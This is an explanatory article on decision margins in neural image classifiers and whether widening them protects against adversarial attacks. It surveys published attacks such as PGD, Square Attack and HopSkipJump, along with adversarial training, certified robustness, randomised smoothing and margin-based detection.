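# Does widening a classifier's decision margin protect it against several kinds of adversarial attack at once?

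## What is a classifier's margin, and what kinds of attack threaten it?

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might label a photograph "panda" or an email "spam". Its margin at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the assigned class changes. Interest in this distance grew after researchers found that it is often tiny for neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. An attacker can change a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and still cause the network to mislabel it.

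In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the small change to an image that most increased a deep network's prediction error. They found that the same altered image could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows two panda pictures that look identical to the human eye, but the network labels only one of them "panda". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies the use of such inputs as an evasion attack, which happens after training. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data or the model itself. Much of the evidence on evasion comes from images, where pixel values vary almost continuously and an attacker can apply gradient methods directly.

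### From scores to a distance

For each class the network computes one number, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. Write z_y(x) for the logit of the correct class y at input x. The logit margin is the lead of the correct class over its best rival:

φ(x) = z_y(x) − max z_k(x), where k runs over all the other classes

A positive φ(x) means a correct answer and a negative one means an error. At zero there is a tie, and the tied inputs together make up the decision boundary. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, define the margin in input space as the shortest distance from x to that boundary:

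R_p(x) = min ‖x̂ − x‖_p, over all x̂ with φ(x̂) = 0

The subscript p indicates how distance is measured. *DeepFool* (2015), an early attack, searches for the smallest change to x that alters its label and treats the size of that change as the classifier's robustness at x, which is the same idea as the margin.

A large logit margin does not by itself mean a wide margin in input space. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two classes, and its logit margin φ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with weights (3, 4). If φ equals 10 at x, it falls fastest when x moves directly against the weight vector, and each unit moved that way lowers it by √(3² + 4²) = 5. The boundary is therefore 10/5 = 2 units away in Euclidean distance, and the nearest boundary point is x shifted by (−1.2, −1.6). If both weights and the constant are doubled, the logit margin at x becomes 20, but φ also falls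 twice as fast, so the distance is still 2. The distance here is the logit margin divided by the fastest rate at which it can fall.

A deep network's boundary curves, so no such division gives its margin exactly. The usual estimate, which Brooks and colleagues describe, still divides the difference between two logits by the size of that difference's gradient with respect to the input. It is accurate only to the extent that the network is roughly linear between x and the boundary. The gradient's size must be measured in the "dual" of the norm used for distance. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so the example above could use it for both.

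The idea of a margin is older than adversarial examples. It comes from support vector machines, which choose the flat surface that separates two classes and lies farthest from the nearest training points.

### How much the attacker may change

Researchers have to specify a perturbation type and a budget, written ε, before they can say that a classifier resists an attack. The type is usually a norm. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single value, the l2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. Under l2, attacks tend to change some pixels a lot and most of the others very little. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) give the standard conditions for x̂ to be an adversarial example of a correctly classified image x with true class y: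 the top class at x̂ is not y, ‖x̂ − x‖_p is at most ε, and x̂ is a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

The most common budget is 8/255 in l-infinity. Image files commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to 8 steps, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255. The leaderboard also has an l2 track on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, which comes to about 2.3 steps per value if the attacker spreads it evenly over an image's 3,072 values.

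A linear model is the easiest place to see why such small changes can matter, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation on one. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε, in whichever direction pushes the score toward the wrong answer, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and ε at 8/255, the shift is about 9.6, nearly enough to erase a lead of 10. The paper argues that this linear behaviour is also the primary cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. That question is still open, and Brooks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody knows the exact reason.

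Some changes to an image can't be usefully measured by any norm. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, shifting it sideways or blurring it leaves the subject obvious to a person but alters thousands of values, many by far more than 8/255, so an l-infinity margin of 8/255 doesn't guarantee protection against such changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore treat rotations, translations and occlusions separately from the norm-bounded attacks they study.

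Once the type of attack and its budget are fixed, two percentages describe a model. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly when nobody attacks. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack has tried to change each one within the budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of inputs with a correct label and a margin above ε. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on that figure, because an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. Evaluators reduce the problem by running several attacks and counting an input as robust only if it survives all of them, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does for its "ensemble accuracy". *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean accuracy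 and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so the attacks make it mislabel about 18 of every 100 test images that it would otherwise label correctly.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to send it queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, call an attack score-based if the queries return confidence scores and decision-based if they return only a label.

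White-box attackers can compute the gradient of the loss, a number L that measures how wrong the network's output is, with respect to every input value. The simplest use of it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacker moves each value by the whole budget at once, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single jump with many short steps. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget, computes the gradient there, moves each value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and projects the result back into the permitted set. For l-infinity, projecting means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The attacker then repeats this from the new point. For example, suppose a colour value starts at 120, with a budget of 8, steps of 2 and no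 random start. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and clipping then keeps it there. If the gradient turns negative along the way, the value moves back down, which cannot happen in FGSM's single jump.

PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to withstand PGD, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The network and its margins were the same each time, so accuracy fell because the search improved.

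Square Attack (Andriushchenko and colleagues) uses only the model's output scores. The attacker tries to shrink the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, as in the logit margin. The l-infinity version begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, which shift each colour value by +ε or −ε. In each round, the attacker picks a square patch at a random position, sets the change to each colour channel within it to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and queries the model. The attacker keeps the patch if the gap has shrunk and discards it otherwise. The patches get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the search ends when the label flips or the attacker runs out of queries (10,000 by default). Because the attack uses no gradients, gradient masking, where a model's gradients are uninformative although adversarial examples lie nearby, does not block it.

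HopSkipJump, from Chen and colleagues, uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, such as the original image blended with enough random noise to change the label, and moves back towards the original by repeating three steps. First, a binary search along the line between the two images finds a point right next to the decision boundary. Next, the attacker nudges that point in many random directions and queries the label each time. Averaging these directions, after reversing those that restore the correct label, gives an estimate of which direction leads away from the correct class. Finally, the attacker takes a step in that direction, halving the step size until the label is wrong, and returns to the binary search.

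HopSkipJump comes closer to measuring a margin than PGD or Square does. PGD and Square look for any error within a fixed perturbation budget, whereas HopSkipJump searches for the closest input to the original that gets a wrong label, which is almost exactly the definition of R_p(x). The distance to any adversarial example it finds is therefore an upper bound on the margin. Chen and colleagues ran it on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no defence. The median l2 distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. For the l-infinity version, the median after 20,000 queries was 0.005, slightly more than one pixel-value step of 1/255. Query counts matter because an operator can limit them. In 2019, Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute.

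The last kind of access requires no answers from the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model whose parameters are available, and then submits them to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives the strict version, in which the attacker makes no queries to the target while generating the examples. Some attackers do query the target first, to train a substitute that imitates it. Chen and colleagues counted transfer as a decision-based attack, but more recent work such as *Contract And Conquer* (2026) lists it separately from score-based and decision-based attacks, and points out that a transferred example is not guaranteed to succeed. The success rate depends heavily on the pair of models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%.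 Mądry and colleagues found that success varied considerably even on a single target. Their network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. It kept 64.2% against 7-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0% against examples from a copy trained only on unaltered images, so the second surrogate was nearly useless to the attacker.

The attacker's access to the model and the type of perturbation vary independently. For example, PGD, Square and HopSkipJump all have l-infinity and l2 versions. A claim that a model resists "several families of attack" could therefore mean attacks with several kinds of access under one norm, or attacks under several norms with one kind of access, and these two claims need different evidence.

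### Training against the attack

The best-known defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, E for the average over the data and δ for the change to the input. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed inputs. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current model, and updates the parameters using the altered images and their correct labels. If the loss were small for every permitted δ, no permitted change could fool the model.

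The inner search is the weak point. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for it and gave clean and altered images equal weight in training. This cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, a network can overfit to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD. For CIFAR-10 they instead trained with 7 PGD steps of size 2.

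The min-max formula does not compute a margin. Training moves the boundary away from an input because the loss is high where the boundary lies within the budget ε. Once the area within ε of the input is safe, training does little to move the boundary further. Other methods include an estimate of the margin R_p(x) in the loss.

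## Does a wide margin stop attackers whatever access they have?

A wide margin protects any single input whatever access the attacker has, provided the margin is larger than the attacker's budget. If the margin R_p(x) exceeds ε, every input within ε of x gets the same answer as x, so an attacker who must stay within ε cannot change the answer. PGD uses gradients, Square Attack uses scores, HopSkipJump uses labels and a transfer attack uses another model, but all of them must choose a point within ε of x.

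An attacker's access matters once the margin is smaller than the budget. Suppose the budget is 8/255 in l-infinity and an image has a margin of 5/255. Some altered version of the image within the budget is then misclassified, and the attacker's access affects how easily they can find it. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was about 18 percentage points more accurate against examples transferred from an independently trained copy than against 20-step PGD. So for at least about 18 of every 100 test images, the margin was below 8/255 but the transferred example did not fool the network.

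An attacker without gradients can use any misclassified point within the budget, not just the nearest one. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many directions lead to such points. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one at right angles to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. An image close to the boundary in one direction is therefore usually close to it in many others, which should help an attacker searching without gradients.

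The protection applies input by input, so a high average margin can mislead. If two images have margins of 2/255 and 30/255, their average is 16/255, but only the second resists a budget of 8/255. Two images with margins of 9/255 have a much lower average, yet both resist. A margin in one norm also doesn't guarantee safety against other perturbation types. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong at x, a stability guarantee only means that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

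### Why a failed attack is weaker evidence than a margin

The argument above depends on the true margin, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within ε of x is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the running time of every known exact method can grow very rapidly with network size. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) reports that exact methods are practical only up to about 100,000 activations.

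A successful attack puts an upper limit on the margin, but a failed one may only mean that the search missed an adversarial example. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) encountered this problem in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* when they used FGSM to locate the boundary. In networks trained for many epochs past the point of lowest test loss, gradients far from the boundary were often so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and FGSM became much less effective there.

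Comparing attacks helps a little. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated margins with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label. They compared the share of images that were correctly classified with an estimated margin above 8/255 to robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points across their CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods can only err by overstating robustness.

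### Why the logit margin is not the margin

The logit margin is easy to read off the output, but rescaling makes it misleading in a deep network, just as in a linear classifier. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0, and someone multiplies its scores by 10 for every input. The logit margin rises from 2 to 20, and the probability assigned to the top class rises from 84% to more than 99.9999%. The decision boundary doesn't move, because tied scores stay tied. Very large scores can also make some attacks fail for numerical reasons, even though the boundary is in the same place.

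What the logit margin lacks is a rate. Let L be a cap on how fast φ, the logit margin, can change, so that moving the input by a distance d changes φ by at most L·d. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. For φ to fall from φ(x) to zero, the input has to move at least φ(x)/L, which gives

R_p(x) ≥ φ(x) / L

If φ(x) = 3 and L = 6, the margin is at least φ(x)/L = 0.5, so no attacker with a budget of 0.4 can change the answer. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both φ(x) and L by 10, which leaves the ratio at 0.5. The ratio is a certificate, meaning a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, while a successful attack gives an upper bound.

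Brau and colleagues state the theorem in a form that suits networks with many classes. In it, L limits how far the whole list of scores can move per unit of change in the input, and the l2 certificate is the logit margin divided by √2·L. The √2 is needed because the attacker can lower the correct class's score and raise a rival's at the same time. If both scores move by a, the list moves a distance of √2·a, but the gap between the two scores shrinks by 2a. For l-infinity, the factor is 2 instead of √2. With L = 1 and a logit margin of 0.4, the l2 certificate is 0.4/√2, or about 0.283, just over 72/255. Computing it takes one pass through the network.

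Nearly every standard network has a Lipschitz constant, but its value is not known after training. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound with little compute, but that bound is usually far too high. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024. With that bound, a logit margin of 10 certifies an l2 radius of only 0.007, which is less than two steps of a single colour value.

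Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A linear layer meets this condition if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector, and the common activation functions already meet it. With L fixed at 1, training can't enlarge the logit margin by scaling up the scores, so any increase in the margin also widens the certified radius.

The drawback of Lipschitz models has been weak performance on large datasets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that most had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from growing further. Their design uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so keep the layer-by-layer bound tight. It also replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. They scaled it to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8%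 over earlier Lipschitz models at an l2 radius of 1.

### How much researchers can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so no attack within ε can push accuracy below it. On CIFAR-10, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a Lipschitz network with 81.6% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 70.6% at an l2 radius of 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. These radii are small. A perturbation of size 36/255, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about two-thirds of one intensity step.

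The same paper lists models that other researchers trained for l-infinity certificates, with both bounds side by side (CIFAR-10, in percent):

| Training method | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 35.3 |
| TAPS | 8/255 | 49.1 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
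| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9 | 35.4 | 35.3 |

True robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, so at 8/255 it is known to within half a point, but it is only about 35%. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, with no certified lower bound. Its true robust accuracy could be close to 75%, but the only evidence for that is failed attacks.

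### Randomised smoothing

The other main way to get a certificate, randomised smoothing, puts no constraint on the network's architecture. The operator adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and returns the class with the most votes. The certificate applies only to this voting procedure, and the underlying network may be as fragile as before.

It works because a small shift of the input only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class takes at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the l2 margin of the smoothed classifier is at least

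σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 the certified radius is 0.64, and with p = 0.99 it is 1.16.

The operator has to estimate p from a finite sample of votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a common setting of 10,000 noisy copies and a risk level of 0.001, meaning the certificate for an input has at most a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the operator can only conclude that p is at least about 0.9993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ.

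Smoothing is slow because it uses many copies of each input. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports an inference time of 53 seconds on ImageNet for one of its models, against 1 minute 20 seconds for classical smoothing methods. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing.

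The network also has to recognise very noisy images. The Laplace-bridged paper collects results for l1 certificates, which use other noise distributions. In those results, an earlier method based on uniform noise certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 when its network had trained on noisy images. Without that training it certified 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

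A newer remedy is to clean each copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classification. Much of the recent progress builds on this idea. The contrastive-denoising work reports gains of up to 6.4% over the original version on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5. On the much easier MNIST digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

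### When the logit margin ranks inputs correctly

Both kinds of certificate need special training or many passes through the network. An operator who only wants to know which inputs are fragile may need less. The logit margin is enough if inputs with small logit margins also have small input-space margins. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if the two margins put all inputs in the same order. They prove that this is exactly the condition under which, for any budget, some threshold on the logit margin separates the inputs with input-space margins above the budget from the rest. Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't affect margin consistency, since it leaves the order unchanged.

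They tested 19 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models, most of them from RobustBench and trained against l-infinity attacks. For each model, they compared the logit margins of 10,000 test images with margins estimated by FAB. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and 0 when they are unrelated. All the CIFAR-100 models scored between 0.74 and 0.85, and 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 models scored between 0.68 and 0.82. A τ of 0.75 means that the same image ranks as more fragile by both measures in roughly seven out of eight random pairs. Five ImageNet models scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

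This is good enough for screening, with some false alarms. For one CIFAR-10 model, trained with standard adversarial training, τ was 0.75. Flagging every image with a logit margin below 11.04 caught 95% of the images with input margins under 8/255, but also 23% of the others. For another CIFAR-10 model the equivalent threshold was 1.20, so a logit margin of 5 would mark an image as fragile in the first model and safe in the second.

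The two exceptions had τ of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of threshold wrongly flagged about 83% of their robust images. Both models were trained with methods that try to enlarge the input-space margin directly. One of them had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19, so a model whose logit margin ranks images poorly can still be robust. The training method alone doesn't explain the low τ, because an l2 model from one of the two methods had a τ of 0.66. Ngnawé and colleagues partly repaired the ranking by training a small extra network to predict the margin from the model's internal features, which raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62.

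Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that logit margins rank images correctly by true margin. With L = 1, one image could have a logit margin of 0.2 and a true margin of 0.2, and another a logit margin of 0.1 and a true margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the Lipschitz bound, but the logit margins rank them in the wrong order. The certificate is valid for both images but very loose for the second.

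### Using the margin to detect attacks

Margins can also help a defender after an attack has succeeded. Suppose an attacker changes the label of x by moving it at most ε. The altered input then has a margin of at most ε, because the original lies within ε of it and has a different label. A defender who could measure margins would catch every such attack by rejecting all inputs with a margin of ε or less, but would also reject unaltered inputs that lie near the boundary.

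Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, turn this into a test on the scores. They prove that if an l2 attack changes the predicted class, the wrong class's logit margin is at most √2·L·ε minus the original input's logit margin. The attacker uses part of the budget to reach the boundary, and only the rest can build a margin for the wrong class. With L = 1, ε = 0.5 and an original margin of 0.3, the wrong class's margin is at most 0.41. The defender doesn't know the original margin, but can safely assume it was zero and reject any input whose margin is below 0.71.

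On a network with a known Lipschitz constant of 1, this rule caught every successful attack, as the proof implies. It also rejected 10.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. A rule based on the same network's certified radius rejected 59.0% of them at ε = 0.3. If both rules use the same constants, they are algebraically identical. The gap between 31.5% and 59.0% would then have to come from how the experimenters calculated the radii or chose the images, so it would not be evidence for the lemma.

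An ordinary pre-trained classifier has no useful known L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one around each input. The simpler of their two detectors runs a ten-step gradient attack on the input, within distance ε, and derives L from the drop in the logit margin. Because the search never goes further than ε, the published formulas reduce to rejecting the input if the ten steps change its label. The detector in effect estimates the margin by attacking the input, so it can miss a nearby boundary, as any attack can. The second detector also finds a nearby point with a higher logit margin and uses it in its estimate.

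On a standard CIFAR-10 network, both detectors rejected all the adversarial examples in the main test, but the simpler one also rejected 15.3% of unaltered images at ε = 0.05, 29.5% at 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. Results were better on ImageNet. On a vision transformer at ε = 0.1, the second detector caught every attack and rejected 3.6% of unaltered images, while A²D, an earlier detector without guarantees, caught 89.5% of attacks and rejected 11.2% of unaltered images.

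The formal guarantee covers only some of these rejections. It holds when the local estimate of L is at least as large as a value that depends on the unaltered original, so an experimenter can check the condition but an operator can't. On the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, about three-quarters of the adversarial examples met it. Zhang and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that maximised the wrong class's lead. The attack never got past the detectors on CIFAR-10 and got past them in at most 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet, but the share of examples that met the condition on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 fell to about 9%. Taking the largest of several estimates of L raised that share to 98% for the simpler detector and 77.5% for the other, but made the detectors slower and somewhat more likely to reject unaltered images.

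False alarms are the main obstacle to using such a detector, and wider margins reduce them. After Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained the CIFAR-10 network with an l2 budget of 0.5, the second detector rejected 32.2% of unaltered images at ε = 0.5, down from 93.6%, and still caught 99.6% of the attacks.

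## How is a classifier trained to have a wider margin?

Training changes a network's parameters step by step, following the gradient of a loss. Widening margins this way requires knowing how each margin responds to a small change in the parameters. This is hard to compute because finding a margin means searching for the nearest boundary point, and every update moves the boundary. One solution is to estimate the margin from the scores and gradients at the input. Another is to find a point on the boundary and improve the scores there.

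### Estimating the margin at the input

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, put the linear estimate of the margin, the gap between two scores divided by the size of that gap's gradient, into the loss for each image x with correct class y:

max over k ≠ y of max{ 0, γ + (z_k(x) − z_y(x)) / ‖∇z_k(x) − ∇z_y(x)‖_q }

The constant γ is the margin the trainer wants every image to have, and q denotes the dual of the norm used for distance. For l-infinity distances, the dual is the l1 norm, which sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4) and a logit margin of 10, the l-infinity margin is therefore 10/(3 + 4), or about 1.43, while the l2 margin is 2.

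Suppose γ is 8/255. A correctly classified image 5/255 from the boundary adds 3/255 to the loss, because its margin is 3/255 less than γ. A misclassified image 2/255 from the boundary adds 10/255, which is the distance to the boundary plus γ. An image with a margin of 8/255 or more adds nothing.

Elsayed and colleagues also apply the penalty to hidden layers, where the margin is the smallest change to a layer's output that would flip the classifier's answer. A wide margin at a hidden layer doesn't guarantee one at the input, since earlier layers may amplify a small change to the image.

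Because this loss already contains a gradient, an exact parameter update would need second derivatives, which take a lot of memory to compute. The trainer instead treats the denominator as a constant during each update and recomputes it at the next step. On MNIST this shortcut barely changed accuracy, and training with it took 20% to 60% longer than ordinary training. However, it makes the loss a less faithful measure of the actual distance, because holding the denominator fixed means the update still pushes towards larger scores, even though scaling up the scores doesn't move the boundary.

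The paper reports that its gains over common baselines under attack reach 21% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet. These results predate AutoAttack.

### Training at the nearest boundary point

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, look for the boundary instead of estimating its distance from the input. MMA stands for "max-margin adversarial". For each correctly classified image they search for the shortest successful perturbation, δ*, which is the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Its length is the margin R(x). The trainer then minimises

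Σ max{ 0, d_max − R(x) } over correct images + β · Σ J(x) over misclassified images

where J is an ordinary classification loss, β sets the balance between the two sums, and d_max is a cap beyond which a wider margin earns nothing more.

Training widens the margin by lowering the loss at x + δ*, the nearest point to x on the decision boundary. Suppose that in the direction of δ*, the logit margin is 4 − 0.5d, where d is the size of the change in steps of 1/255. It reaches zero at d = 8, so the margin is 8/255. If an update raises the logit margin at that point from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the slope unchanged, the logit margin reaches zero at d = 9 instead.

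Ding and colleagues prove that if the loss and the norm are smooth, the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters is a multiple of the gradient of the loss at δ*. For ReLU networks and the l-infinity norm, which are not smooth, they prove the weaker result that changing the parameters in some direction both lowers the loss at δ* and widens the margin.

Adversarial training with a fixed budget does not guarantee a wider margin. Suppose an image has a margin of 4/255, its logit margin at distance d/255 is 2 − 0.5d, and the training budget ε is 8/255. At d = 8 the logit margin is −2. An update might raise that value to −1 but make the logit margin fall faster near the image, so that it reaches zero at d = 3. The loss at 8/255 would improve while the margin shrank from 4/255 to 3/255. Ding and colleagues show that fixed-budget training, with the logit margin as its loss, raises a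 lower bound on the margin when ε is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound when ε is larger.

Their experiments fit this account. A CIFAR-10 network trained from the start with ε = 24/255 never exceeded about 11% accuracy, even on unaltered images. When they raised ε from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data), the same kind of network reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% at a test budget of 8/255.

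MMA takes this idea further by giving each image its own ε. For each correctly classified image the trainer:

1. runs PGD with the perturbation length stored from the last time the image came up;
2. moves along the direction that PGD found, by repeated halving, until the correct class is about to lose its lead;
3. stores the new length, and trains on the altered image if that length is below d_max.

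Training uses misclassified images unaltered. For correctly classified images, training only on the boundary points made the loss so flat around the images that PGD became worse at finding the boundary. Ding and colleagues therefore gave the unaltered images a third of the weight.

Of 500 tracked training images, 37.8% ended with margins below 0.05 after fixed-budget training at an l2 budget of 2.5, while many others ended above 2.5. After MMA training with a cap of 3.0, 20.4% ended below 0.05. In l-infinity tests, which combined white-box PGD with transfer attacks, MMA's benefit appeared mostly at large budgets. An MMA network trained with a cap of 32/255 kept 47.2% accuracy at 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255, compared with 46.5% and 12.3% for fixed-budget training at 8/255. The two networks had nearly the same clean accuracy.

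### Penalising a change of answer

TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), widens margins without measuring them. It divides robust errors into images the classifier gets wrong without any attack and images it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

TRADES has one loss term for each kind of error:

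min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output at x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's output at x with its output at the worst nearby point x′, without using the label. In practice this term is the KL divergence between the two lists of class probabilities, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

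If the boundary passes within ε of x, some x′ in that neighbourhood gets a different top class. f(x) and f(x′) must then differ, and the simplest way to reduce the penalty on that difference is to move the boundary away from x. The penalty also stabilises wrong answers, because it discourages any departure from f(x) even when f(x) is incorrect. It needs no labels, so a trainer can also apply it to unlabelled images.

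The search for x′ uses PGD, starting from x plus a tiny amount of random noise. Without the noise, PGD would have no direction to follow, because the two outputs are identical at x and the gradient there is zero.

The parameter λ controls the weight of the second term. On a small CIFAR-10 network, increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

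Zhang and colleagues trained a larger network with 1/λ = 1 and tested it under white-box and transfer attacks at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Its accuracy was 88.6% on clean images, 49.1% under 20-step PGD, 70.1% on examples transferred from a network trained with Mądry's method, and 87.6% on examples transferred from an undefended network. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 entries and let attackers see only the defended models' predicted labels. The mean l2 change needed to fool the winning entry was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

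### Boundary thickness

TRADES restricts how much the class probabilities can change near an image. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, define a way to measure how gradually those probabilities change near the boundary. Take two points, x_r and x_s, that the classifier assigns to classes i and j, and let g be the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. Moving in a straight line from x_r to x_s takes g from positive to negative. Boundary thickness is the average length of the stretch on which g lies between two chosen values, α and β:

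Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(x(t)) < β} dt ], with x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s

The indicator 1{…} is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The experiments use α = 0 and β = 0.75, with a training image as x_r and an adversarial version of it as x_s, made by an l2 attack that targets a random other class.

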